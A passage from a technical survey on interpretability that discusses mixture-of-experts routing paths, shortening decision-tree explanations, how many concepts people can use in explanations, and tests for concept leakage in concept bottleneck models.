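Other classifiers showed that information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the router does not use such surface features. Some of the difference may be due to size, since the blind part has 2,848 dimensions and can hold more of almost any kind of information than the 32 dimensions the router reads. Comparing those 32 with 32 random dimensions from the blind part would help to show how much size matters.

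### Tokens that share a path

To see what paths mean, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. For each token, they recorded the highest-scored expert in each layer from 8 to 16 (the top-1 path), then grouped tokens with identical paths.

Many groups contained words from different languages with related meanings. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third contained brand names, including Adidas and the Chinese name of Lenovo. An analyst could name these paths "abroad", "substances in food and blood" and "brands". The words in each group aren't connected by spelling, so the groups can't be a by-product of repeated tokens.

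The same token can also take different paths depending on context. For 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paths looked different when the colon came before a type in Python code, introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. Ye and colleagues present this result as a drawing and do not measure how much the three sets of paths overlap. Language models wrote the test sentences, and the result does not show how often context changes a token's path in ordinary text.

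Ye and colleagues chose these striking examples themselves, and their numerical results are less convincing. To get those results, they sorted the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the full hidden state, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer from 8 to 16. They took 100 groups of each kind and used an automated check to remove any without a clear meaning.

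At least 95% of the groups passed, whichever part of the hidden state they came from. The check therefore gives no reason to think that the visible part is more monosemantic than the rest. Groups from the blind part pass easily because they mostly repeat one token, and a group that contains "of" ten times is simple to describe. It would be useful to know how many random groups of tokens pass the same check.

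In samples of ten tokens per group, groups from the blind part contained an average of 1.1 distinct tokens, those from the full hidden state 1.4, and those from the visible part 4.3. Since the groups from the visible part are as easy to interpret as the others, they seem to contain different words that share a function. This supports the idea that the router responds more to meaning than to spelling.

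But these groups are k-means clusters, not expert paths. Ye and colleagues used k-means to make the comparison fair, because the other two kinds of vector don't produce paths. A cluster can include tokens that go to different experts and exclude tokens that share a top expert with its members. The 95% and 4.3 figures therefore apply to groups closely related to paths. The evidence that paths themselves are monosemantic consists of the examples and the statement that thousands of other groups are similar.

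### Most paths have too few tokens to name

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, the number of possible top-1 paths is

$$32^9 = 2^{45} \approx 35.2 \text{ trillion}.$$

The 10 million tokens can occupy at most one in 3.5 million of the possible paths. If tokens took paths at random, any two would have a 1 in 35.2 trillion chance of sharing one. Ten million tokens form about 50 trillion pairs, so we would expect only one or two pairs to match. Finding thousands of groups of several tokens that share a path is therefore strong evidence that routing has structure.

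They don't show that most tokens are in such a group. An analyst names a path by looking at what its tokens have in common, which is impossible if the path has only one token. Ye and colleagues don't report how many tokens were alone on their path.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, give the figures for a different model, with 24 layers of 16 experts. In 7.18 million tokens they counted 6,263,708 distinct top-1 paths through all the layers. We can work out a minimum for the number of solitary tokens. If $u$ paths have one token each and the other paths have at least two, then

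$$u + 2\,(6.26 - u) \le 7.18,$$

in millions, which means that $u$ is at least 5.35 million. At least 74% of the tokens were therefore the only ones on their path. Paths through nine layers would be shared more often, so the share for gpt-oss-20b could be much lower.

Gu and colleagues describe the same data as tokens clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths. This would be true however the tokens were routed, because there are about $10^{29}$ possible paths and only 7 million tokens. The recognisable content of the most common paths is better evidence for structure. Some carry mostly punctuation, and others carry personal names, verbs of speech such as "said", or temporal expressions.

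Common paths are thus the easiest to name, but they belong to the kinds of token an auditor is least likely to ask about. An explanation might matter most for an unusual word in an unusual context, and no other token in the collection may share that word's path.

An analyst can get more tokens per path by using fewer layers. Four layers of 32 experts allow about a million top-1 paths, or ten tokens per path on average in a collection of 10 million. But leaving out a layer also removes a distinction, so a date may again be grouped with the spices. Adding the other three experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in each layer would leave fewer tokens per path, because nine layers would then allow about $10^{41}$ paths.

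### Designs that make routes easier to name

A developer who can still choose the architecture can reduce these problems in advance by limiting the variety of paths. Each layer ordinarily has its own router, but in PathMoE, a design by Gu and colleagues, several consecutive layers share the same router weights. A token's hidden state changes only gradually from layer to layer, so a shared router tends to make similar choices throughout the block, although its choice can still change between layers.

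In the PathMoE model with 0.9 billion parameters, blocks of four layers worked best. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 49.6%, compared with 47.5% for independent routers. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 12.91 to 12.29. Speed and memory use barely changed. A version with 16 billion parameters did better than its ordinary counterpart on 10 of 12 tasks. PathMoE also trained well without the usual penalty for uneven use of the experts.

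The gain for naming is smaller than these results suggest. The number of distinct paths fell to 5.1 million for the same 7.18 million tokens, and by the calculation above, at least 42% of tokens still took a path that no other token took. Gu and colleagues didn't ask people or language models to label the paths, so the evidence that the paths have clearer meanings is limited to word clouds and statistics on how concentrated the paths are.

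In a more promising experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a PathMoE model for 5,000 steps, just over 1% of the full training, then identified its most common paths and continued training with only those paths allowed. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100, and 48.9% with 500, about the same as the unrestricted model's 48.7%. People could read examples for all 500 paths and name each one. In a collection of 7 million tokens, each path would have about 14,000 tokens on average. Paths this broad might again mix unrelated topics, which the researchers did not check.

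When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts in every layer, perplexity rose by 5,328% in the ordinary model but by only 237% in PathMoE. They count this as robustness, but if it matters less which expert processes a token, the name of the path may also explain less about how the model produced its output. Only interventions on the experts can show how much the path affects the output.

Developers who adopt PathMoE have to train a new model and find a suitable block size. In preliminary tests, Gu and colleagues found no benefit from using PathMoE with expert-choice routing, in which experts select tokens. They have not tried PathMoE on models above 16 billion parameters.

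Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, change how the router computes its scores. Each expert has a trained vector, called a semantic anchor, and its score for a token with hidden state $h$ is

$$r_i = \tau \cos(h, a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the anchor and $\tau$ is here a temperature that the experts in a layer share. An ordinary router also compares the token with one vector per expert, but the length of that vector affects the score. Suppose the token is (1, 0) and two experts have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Ordinary scores are 1 and 3, so the second expert wins. The cosines are 1.0 and 0.6, so with anchors the first expert wins, because the token points exactly in its direction.

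This makes a routing decision easier to inspect. An analyst can report that the token had a similarity of 0.8 to one anchor and 0.3 to the next, on the same scale for every token. But each anchor is an unnamed list of 512 numbers, so someone still has to look at the tokens near it to find out what it represents, as with any other expert.

Anchors make little difference to accuracy. In models with four layers of 256 experts, perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with an ordinary router. Under a slightly different training schedule, the model with anchors did better, at 12.52 against 12.57. But anchors did not make the experts more coherent. The similarity score for tokens sent to the same expert was 0.232 with anchors and 0.250 with the ordinary router. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depends mainly on the training procedure, including how evenly it makes the model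 use its experts. These models were very small, with about 29 million active parameters in the largest versions, so the effect on accuracy in a modern system is unknown.

A third design uses very many small experts, which avoids the need for paths. If topics share experts because there are too few, adding more should separate them. Lasy and colleagues cite MONET (mixture of monosemantic experts), a 2025 design by Park, Jin and others, as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic when the number of experts is much larger. Results from Herbst and colleagues weakly support this. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 6% of its experts per token, had the best label scores of their three models, but the models also differ in other ways.

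Typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. Lasy and colleagues note, in discussing a similar design, that interpretable routing required more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation. A model with 24 layers of 10,000 experts would also need 240,000 descriptions, compared with 768 for gpt-oss-20b. If such a model selected one expert per layer, a collection of 10 million tokens would provide an average of 1,000 examples per expert. That could be plenty of evidence for naming an expert, but two layers together would allow 100 million paths, so most paths would have no examples.

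## Shortening a path into an explanation people can use

A correctly recorded and well-named path can still be hard to use. Some of its conditions may not affect the output, and a reader cannot tell which ones from a long path alone. In a decision tree, an analyst can find these conditions with a mechanical procedure. Grouping the remaining conditions under concept names and deciding how many a reader can handle both take judgement.

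### Conditions that make no difference

A decision tree for "x1 or x2" outputs 1 if at least one of two yes/no inputs is 1. It tests x1 first and outputs 1 if x1 is 1. Otherwise, it tests x2 and outputs that value. For the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, the path has two conditions, but the first is redundant because x2 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x1.

The redundant condition x1 = 0 still affected the run, because it led the program to test x2. The shortened path leaves it out and keeps only what was enough for the output. An organisation should therefore store the full path as a record of the run, even if it shows people only the short one.

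Rearranging the tree doesn't remove the redundancy. If the tree tests x2 first, the path for x1 = 1, x2 = 0 includes the redundant condition x2 = 0. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this for any number of inputs in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. Whichever input the tree tests first, a 1 ends the path and a 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer input. With 20 inputs, every correct tree has a path of 20 conditions that leads to the output 1, and 19 of them are redundant.

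### Sufficient conditions and minimal changes

Izza and colleagues work with two kinds of short explanation. Let $\kappa$ be the function that the tree computes, $v$ the input and $c = \kappa(v)$ the output. A set $X$ of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in $v$ guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

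An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that would no longer guarantee the output if any one of them were removed. It explains why the model gave that output.

A contrastive explanation answers "why not another output?" It is a set $Y$ of features that can change the output while all the others keep their values,

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c,$$

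again with no feature to spare.

In a tree, the analyst can find every contrastive explanation by going through the leaves with a different output and listing the features that keep the input from reaching each one. The loan tree from the first section has three approval leaves. The refused applicant has debt payments of 45% of her income, seven months in her job, savings worth one and a half instalments, and a missed payment on her record.

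| Conditions that lead to approval | Where the applicant differs |
|---|---|
| Debts above 40%, at least 12 months in the job | Job |
| Debts above 40%, less than 12 months in the job, savings of at least two instalments | Savings |
| Debts of 40% or less, no missed payment | Debts and missed payment |

Each row gives one contrastive explanation. If one row's list contained another's, the analyst would delete the longer list. The applicant could have got the loan with more time in the job, with more savings, or with both lower debts and a clean record.

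An abductive explanation must contain at least one feature from every row, because otherwise someone could change only the features in that row and get an approval. Here it must contain the job, the savings, and either the debts or the missed payment. "Debts, job and savings" is her whole path, so none of the path's features are redundant. "Job, savings and missed payment" is also sufficient, but the program never tested for a missed payment in her case. Izza and colleagues therefore explain a path by searching only among the features it tests.

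That restriction can mislead when someone wants advice. If the analyst ignores the features the applicant's path doesn't test, the last row lists only "debts". Lower debts would help some applicants on the same path, but not her. A contrastive explanation for a particular person should use the whole application.

### Removing conditions one at a time

Izza and colleagues give a procedure for shortening a single path:

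1. Treat every feature that the path does not test as free to take any value.
2. Free one of the path's own features as a trial.
3. Walk through the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that the path's condition allows.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different output, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
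5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the path's other features. Those still fixed at the end form the explanation.

In the "x1 or x2" tree, freeing x1 opens both branches at the root, but both lead to output 1 while x2 stays at 1, so x1 remains free. Freeing x2 as well lets the walk reach output 0, so the procedure fixes x2 again and returns it alone.

One pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only open more branches, so a feature needed early on will still be needed later. The running time grows with the size of the tree times the number of features. With one of the two tree-learning tools in the experiments, building a tree took 70 seconds on average and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds.

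No feature can be removed from the result, but a shorter explanation may exist. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take very long in the worst case. One path of ten conditions had 39 abductive explanations of two to four features, so the procedure could return four features when two would be enough. The result depends on the order in which the procedure frees the features, so an analyst can try several orders and keep the shortest explanation.

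The guarantee covers all combinations of values, including impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Izza and colleagues also express the problem as a logical formula, and an analyst can add rules to it that exclude such cases. Excluding them can make more conditions redundant.

The procedure applies to trees with hard branches and one feature per test. In a soft tree, every branch contributes some probability to the result, so a condition is rarely redundant in this strict sense. For a surrogate tree, the guarantee covers only the surrogate's output, not the output of the network it approximates.

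### How much redundancy real trees contain

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy on 67 public datasets. In trees of at most six levels built with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, 32.1% of paths contained at least one redundant feature. An older tool, ITI, produced deeper trees on average, and 46.9% of their paths contained one.

The redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible combinations of input values. Real cases are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of actual people with a redundant path could be higher or lower. Redundancy also varies a great deal by task. In the Interpretable AI trees, 86% of paths were redundant on a dataset about cars and none on a dataset of handwritten digits.

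Izza and colleagues also found some redundant paths in each of the 24 trees they took from textbooks and other publications. In trees built by algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards, and one of its paths has five conditions: x is absent from the centre, top left and bottom left, and present in the top right and bottom right. The two conditions on the right-hand squares are enough to guarantee the output, so the other three are redundant.

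Shortening has a modest effect on paths in shallow trees. On the datasets that Izza and colleagues list for Interpretable AI, most paths lost no features. The paths with redundant features lost between 17% and 45% of their features on average, so a path with six features would lose one to three.

In deep trees, an explanation can be much shorter than the path. In a tree built from thyroid data, one path with 40 conditions had explanations of only five or six features. Part of that reduction comes from counting features instead of tests. ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path, and an explanation may combine those thresholds into one interval.

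### Forests

A random forest consists of many trees that vote on the output. If it has 300 trees and each path has six conditions, one prediction involves 1,800 conditions, far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

An analyst can begin by combining the conditions on each quantity. Suppose three trees test whether an applicant's debts exceed 40%, 43% and 47% of income, respectively. For someone at 45%, the results combine into "between 43% and 47%". As long as all the combined conditions hold, every tree votes as it did. With hundreds of thresholds, however, the intervals may become so narrow that the explanation fits almost nobody else.

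The outcome also doesn't depend on every vote. If 200 of the 300 trees vote to refuse and 151 are enough, the analyst can discard the 100 paths that led to an approval and 49 of those that led to a refusal. The remaining 151 paths still guarantee the outcome. But there are many ways to choose the 49, and different choices give different explanations.

Removing features one at a time also works for a forest, but checking whether another output is possible is much harder. In a single tree, the walk only has to find one leaf, while a forest requires suitable leaves in many trees whose conditions the same input can satisfy.

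A small construction shows how hard this can get. Suppose a logic puzzle has $m$ requirements, such as "A or B or not C". Each requirement gets a small tree that votes "yes" when the requirement holds, and we add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". The forest decides by majority among its $2m-1$ trees, so it outputs "yes" only if all $m$ requirements hold. Finding out whether any input leads to "yes" therefore means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient solution.

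For a large forest, the analyst may have to settle for sampling, which means keeping the features in the explanation fixed, drawing the others at random, and counting how often the output changes. A single change proves that the explanation is insufficient. Because even a thousand trials without a change don't prove that it is sufficient, the report should give the number of trials and not claim a guarantee.

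### Grouping conditions under a concept

After removing redundant conditions, the analyst can group the rest under concepts. Removing them first prevents conditions that made no difference from influencing the choice of name. To form the groups, the analyst first merges repeated tests on the same quantity into one interval, then looks for conditions that concern the same property, and then chooses a name that fits all of them.

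The name doesn't show how far the case was from each threshold. "Low capacity to repay" fits the applicant, who had savings of 900 and needed 1,200, but it would fit equally well someone with savings of 1,199, who needed only 1 more to get the loan.

Grouping can also hide which condition could have changed the outcome. For example, "low capacity to repay" covers both her debts and her savings, so it doesn't show which of them mattered in this way. The analyst should therefore work out the contrastive explanations before grouping, and keep conditions that could have changed the outcome separate from those that could not. Or the explanation can give the decisive number next to the name, as in "low capacity to repay (savings of 900, where 1,200 would have led to approval)".

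Some conditions don't need a concept. In a published tree for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, Izza and colleagues examine a 25-year-old with two prior offences. The path also tests for juvenile crimes, but this test is redundant. An explanation using the exact values would be "two prior offences and aged 25", which seems to apply to very few people. With the path's intervals, it becomes "two or three prior offences and aged 25 or under". Izza and colleagues point out that two or more prior offences would always give the same output at that age, although their method doesn't find this wider interval. "At least two prior offences and aged 25 or under" is as short as a concept name such as "young repeat offender" and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

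With images, the raw condition is a threshold on a score that means nothing to most readers, so the explanation needs a name or picture. Mutahar and Miller's trees use sample pictures and label the branches at each node "Similar" and "Not Similar". Each node also shows the threshold, but mainly for experts, so a lay reader can't tell whether a bird only just passed it.

The name of each step should also rule out some of the alternatives. The cat path in the tree of Wan and colleagues includes the step "chordate", but every animal in the CIFAR-10 dataset, from frogs to horses, is a chordate. Readers therefore can't tell from the name which animals the model excluded at that step, even though the branch may well have mattered to the prediction.

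### What readers manage in practice

Mutahar and Miller tested their trees on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group saw trees, and the other saw linear explanations, which add up weighted concepts. Each participant worked through three training examples with the answers explained, then six test images. Participants had to use the explanation to predict which bird species the network would choose, even if the network was wrong. Mutahar and Miller chose birds because few people are experts on them, so participants would have to rely on the explanation.

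Participants also rated their confidence and their agreement with five statements about understanding, satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness and trust. Mutahar and Miller conclude that the trees were more interpretable. The prediction task is the most useful part of this design because it measures what people can do with an explanation, while the ratings measure whether they like it. The trees matched the network's output less often than the linear explanations did, so a reader may find the less faithful explanation easier to follow.

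Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of length directly in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Concept-based explanations can be very long. One example in the paper explains the label "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower".

Researchers recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each person either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images for each class. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes. Those given concepts marked each concept as present or absent in the photograph, and a program used their answers to calculate scores for four possible classes. All participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

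| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per class | 11.6 seconds | n/a | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column treats the class that scores highest, given the concepts a participant marked, as that participant's answer. Guessing would give 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concept labels lead to the model's output, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Even with the shortest explanations, mistakes in recognising concepts lowered participants' scores by about 35 percentage points.

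Going from 8 concepts to 32 made people worse at recognising concepts and hardly changed how well they predicted the output. The extra concepts also took them almost 29 seconds per photograph. Concepts had a small lead over example images, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 31 people, so a gap of five points could easily be chance.

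In a second task, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and asked which they preferred. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. That leaves 12% for the shortest option, four concepts. These preferences may not hold for specialists, since the participants had little experience with machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation if it matched the model more often.

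Wan and colleagues used a different standard for their neural-backed decision trees, counting a model as interpretable if a person can check its prediction and notice when it has made a sizeable mistake. In their user studies, the trees' explanations were more helpful for identifying mistakes, and people preferred them when using the model's help on difficult classification tasks. A path with named steps is well suited to identifying mistakes, because a reader who sees the step "vehicle" for a photograph of a dog knows where the model went wrong. The preference is weaker evidence, since people can prefer an explanation that is merely plausible.

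### How long an explanation should be

Eight is a reasonable maximum for the number of concepts that a lay reader has to check one by one. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people shown 8 concepts predicted the model's output as well as people shown 32 and needed less than half the time. The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts, but their results support this stricter limit for lay readers. Nobody in the study did the prediction task with fewer than 8 concepts, so it doesn't show whether 4 would work better.

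The limit applies to the concepts the reader sees, so the whole tree can use far more. A path of five tests with one concept each is well within the limit, but a path through three nodes with eight concepts each contains 24, as many as some of the flat explanations that people struggled with. A designer could show the two most influential concepts at each node and state how many others contributed.

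Paths should also be short because one misjudged concept sends the reader down the wrong branch of the tree. In a weighted sum, the same mistake may not change the total enough to matter. If a reader judges each step correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of following a path correctly is 51% for three steps and 26% for six. The practical target for paths should therefore be below eight steps, perhaps three to five.

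Some paths will stay too long even without redundant conditions. In a deep tree for data on fatal road accidents, the abductive explanations that Izza and colleagues found for three paths had between 9 and 14 features. Cutting features from such an explanation would make it insufficient, and the reader wouldn't know. The analyst can instead group conditions and let the reader expand each group, or train a shallower tree and measure the loss in accuracy. If the reader mainly wants to know what would have changed the outcome, a contrastive explanation may be enough. For the loan applicant, it needs only one condition, savings of 1,200.

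## Checking that the concepts carry the decision

A short path with sensible concept names can still give the wrong reason for an output. One cause is leakage, in which a concept's score contains information about the label that the concept's name doesn't cover.

### A wing score that contains the species

Suppose a classifier must tell mallards, pigeons and swans apart using one concept, "has wings". All three have wings, so a correct yes/no answer would always be "yes", and the classifier could only guess the species. But the detector gives mallards a score of about 0.63, pigeons about 0.80 and swans about 0.95, perhaps because the swans in the training pictures had their wings spread. A tree with thresholds at 0.70 and 0.90 can then identify almost every bird.

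For a mallard, the explanation would read "has wings (0.63), therefore mallard". The tree did take this path, and the bird does have wings, but so do pigeons and swans, so wings can't be the reason for choosing "mallard". The reason is whatever made the score 0.63 instead of 0.80, which the explanation leaves out. Interventions also go wrong, because if a birdwatcher sees the wings and corrects the score to 1, the tree outputs "swan".

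*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens with four groups of points on a plane, at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two groups. The label is 1 for the groups at −1 and 2, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict it. A detector that turned height into a score in the usual way would give the groups about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding these to "no, no, yes, yes" removes the information needed to predict the label, but the unrounded scores still separate all four groups. In the experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with unrounded scores and 49.5%, or chance level, with rounded ones.

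They found the same effect in handwritten digits, using a test that Mahinpei and colleagues devised in 2021. The model has to classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the data contains no 3s or 4s. Both concepts are therefore false for every digit, yet the model was 67.3% accurate with unrounded scores, compared with 50.5% with rounded ones.

Rounding can lower accuracy because it discards the detector's uncertainty, which can be useful. In another dataset used by Lockhart and colleagues, the concept is impossible to determine for one class, so an uncertain output is a good clue to that class. Rounding reduced accuracy there from 99.7% to 51.9%. They raised it to 95.2% by running the detector many times with random neurons switched off and averaging the rounded outputs.

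*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier work that rounded scores can leak too, though less. One possible cause is the detector's mistakes. If it misses wings only on mallards, a "no wings" score identifies the bird as a mallard.

### Replacing the concepts with random phrases

If a model works equally well with meaningless concepts, its accuracy is no evidence that the named ones matter. Wang and Paschke used this idea to test their concept flow model, the tree with named concepts at its branching points, against a flat concept bottleneck. The procedure has five steps:

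1. Train the model with its named concepts and measure its accuracy on test images.
2. Make a pool of unrelated phrases. Wang and Paschke joined one to five random words from an English word list, which gives phrases like "river bright stone".
3. Replace every named concept with a phrase from the pool, keeping the number of concepts the same.
4. Retrain the weights, leaving the image encoder and the hierarchy unchanged.
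5. Compare the two accuracies, and repeat with other random phrases.

On CIFAR-10, with 60 phrases, the flat model reached 89.20% with random phrases. With named concepts from LaBo, one of the flat models in the earlier comparison, it reached 90.93%. The tree reached 76.46% with random phrases and 91.59% with named concepts. Wang and Paschke summarise such results as a relative gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy with named concepts} - \text{accuracy with random phrases}}{\text{accuracy with random phrases}}.$$

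For the flat model this is 1.73/89.20, or 1.94%. For the tree it is 15.13/76.46, or 19.79%, which they report as 19.78%.

The table shows accuracy with random phrases and the percentage points that named concepts add, again using LaBo for the flat model.

| Dataset | Flat, random phrases | Added by names | Tree, random phrases | Added by names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 1.73 | 76.46% | 15.13 |
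| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 2.48 | 62.00% | 10.29 |
| UCF-101 | 79.15% | 5.47 | 72.76% | 11.84 |
| CUB-200 | 52.23% | 12.90 | 47.08% | 18.60 |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 1.08 | 64.89% | 5.90 |
| ImageNet | 72.82% | 0.04 | 69.61% | 3.27 |

Named concepts add almost nothing to the flat model on ImageNet, but they add nearly 13 points on the bird species. A flat bottleneck can therefore depend on its concepts when the classes are hard to tell apart and there are few phrases.

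### Why a tree needs more random phrases

The similarity between a picture and a phrase is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the picture's CLIP vector. A classifier given the similarities for 512 unrelated phrases has enough information to work out all 512 numbers. It can then do anything that a classifier working directly on the vector could do, whatever the phrases mean.

A flat model separates the classes only once, so all its phrases contribute to the same task. In a tree, each node has to separate its own branches and can't use the phrases at other nodes. Wang and Paschke argue that if a flat model needs on the order of $d$ random phrases, where $d$ is the length of the picture's vector, a tree with $m$ nodes needs on the order of $m \times d$. With a vector of 512 numbers, a four-node tree would need about 2,048 phrases instead of 512.

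Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support the idea that accuracy depends on the number of phrases per node rather than the total. A tree with 16 random phrases at each of its four nodes reached 75.95% accuracy, about the same as a flat model with 16 phrases in total (76.86%). A flat model with 64 phrases, as many as the whole tree, reached 89.78%. When they divided 60 phrases among more nodes, accuracy fell from 88.41% with one node to 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine.

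The absolute numbers in the argument are less useful. The flat model needed only 64 phrases, an eighth of 512, to reach almost 90%, because ten very different classes are easy to separate. The tree also becomes more accurate with random phrases as their number grows. With 512 in total, it reached 90.39%, close to its 91.59% with 60 named concepts.

### What the relative gain leaves out

An accuracy of 76% is still high for a model with meaningless concepts, since random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A path made of phrases like "river bright stone" would end at the correct label about three times out of four.

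The tree's relative gain is ten times the flat model's mainly because the tree does worse with random phrases. With named concepts, the two models are only 0.66 points apart. If the tree had matched the flat model's 89.20% with random phrases, its relative gain would have been 2.7%. Even a useless model can have a high relative gain, since an improvement from 10% to 20% counts as 100%. A report on this test should therefore give the accuracy with named concepts, with random phrases and from guessing.

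Wang and Paschke also penalised a flat model for using many of its 60 random phrases, and at one setting its accuracy fell to 75.84%, about the same as the tree's. The penalty doesn't restrict each class to the concepts on its own path, but the result shows that low accuracy with random phrases can come simply from using fewer of them.

The 15 points that named concepts add to the tree's accuracy could come from the meanings of the phrases or from the way Wang and Paschke selected them. They used Lasso with the class labels to choose the named concepts but drew the meaningless phrases at random. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, choosing task-related concepts at random instead of with Lasso lowered accuracy by about 11 points, so selection seems to account for much of the gain. A fairer comparison would apply the same Lasso step to a large pool of meaningless phrases.

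If accuracy is about the same with named and random concepts, it is therefore not evidence for the names. A large difference shows that the choice of phrases matters, but not that the model uses their meanings. The explanation that included "orange streaks" for a kingfisher came from the same kind of tree that did well on this test.

### Finding the branch where a score leaks

The random-concept test gives one result for the whole model. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead looks for leakage path by path, by comparing yes/no concept labels ("hard" concepts) with a detector's scores ("soft" concepts). Fitting one tree to each and comparing them doesn't work well, because the two trees may sort the cases differently from the first test onwards. Ragkousis and Parbhoo therefore extend a single tree:

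1. Fit a tree to the yes/no labels that people gave the training cases. No detector scores enter this tree, so they can't leak into it.
2. Train a concept detector separately and calibrate it, so that among cases with a score of 70%, about 70% have the concept.
3. At each leaf, take the training cases that ended there and replace the yes/no labels of the concepts on their path with the detector's scores. Keep the yes/no labels for all other concepts.
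4. Try to split the leaf further, with the same minimum number of cases per leaf as before.

If a score can split a leaf that the yes/no labels could not, it contains extra information about the class. The size of the leak is the information gain of the split,

$$H(s) - \left[\frac{|s_1|}{|s|}H(s_1) + \frac{|s_2|}{|s|}H(s_2)\right],$$

where $s$ is the set of cases at the leaf, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two parts, and $H$ is the entropy of the classes in bits. Suppose a leaf holds 50 mallards and 50 pigeons, so its entropy is 1 bit. A threshold on the wing score sends 45 mallards and 15 pigeons one way and 5 mallards and 35 pigeons the other. The entropies of the parts are 0.81 and 0.54, with a weighted average of 0.70, so the wing score leaks about 0.30 bits at this leaf.

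In one experiment, the images showed the digits 6, 8 and 9, and the concepts were size categories such as "length: large". The scores extended three of the fifteen paths. On one of these, a leak of 0.230 bits through "length: large" raised accuracy from 44.91% to 57.70%. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo used scores from a detector trained jointly with the label part, the same path leaked 0.968 bits and accuracy reached 80.65%. Joint training also produced leaks on six paths instead of three.

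The leaked information sometimes makes sense to a person. In an experiment with birds, the yes/no labels couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the detector's confidence that the bird had a solid breast pattern was usually below 70% for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for red-headed ones. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this is because red-bellied woodpeckers often have orange spots on the breast. In intensive-care records, however, one split implied that patients were more likely to survive if the detector was over 90% confident that their kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such rules as a sign of noisy concept labels.

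This method needs concept labels, so an analyst can't apply it directly to a concept flow model. Its findings also depend on the minimum leaf size. On the intensive-care data, it found one leaking split with a minimum of 150 patients per leaf, none with 70 or 50, and two with 30. A small leak may be due to chance, because each split uses the threshold that works best on the training cases. An analyst should therefore check the split on new cases.

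The method also builds its own tree, so someone auditing an existing tree that uses soft scores throughout would learn which scores can leak, but not necessarily at which of that tree's branches. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, accuracy was 46.51% for the yes/no tree, 47.39% for the extended tree, and 55.59% for a tree that used soft scores from the root onwards. Most of the benefit of soft scores therefore came from splits that the extended tree doesn't allow.

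### Estimating leakage without a tree

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage for a whole set of concept scores. If $y$ is the label, $c$ the true concepts and $\hat{c}$ the scores, leakage is

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

which is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. This is the quantity that Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate at each split.

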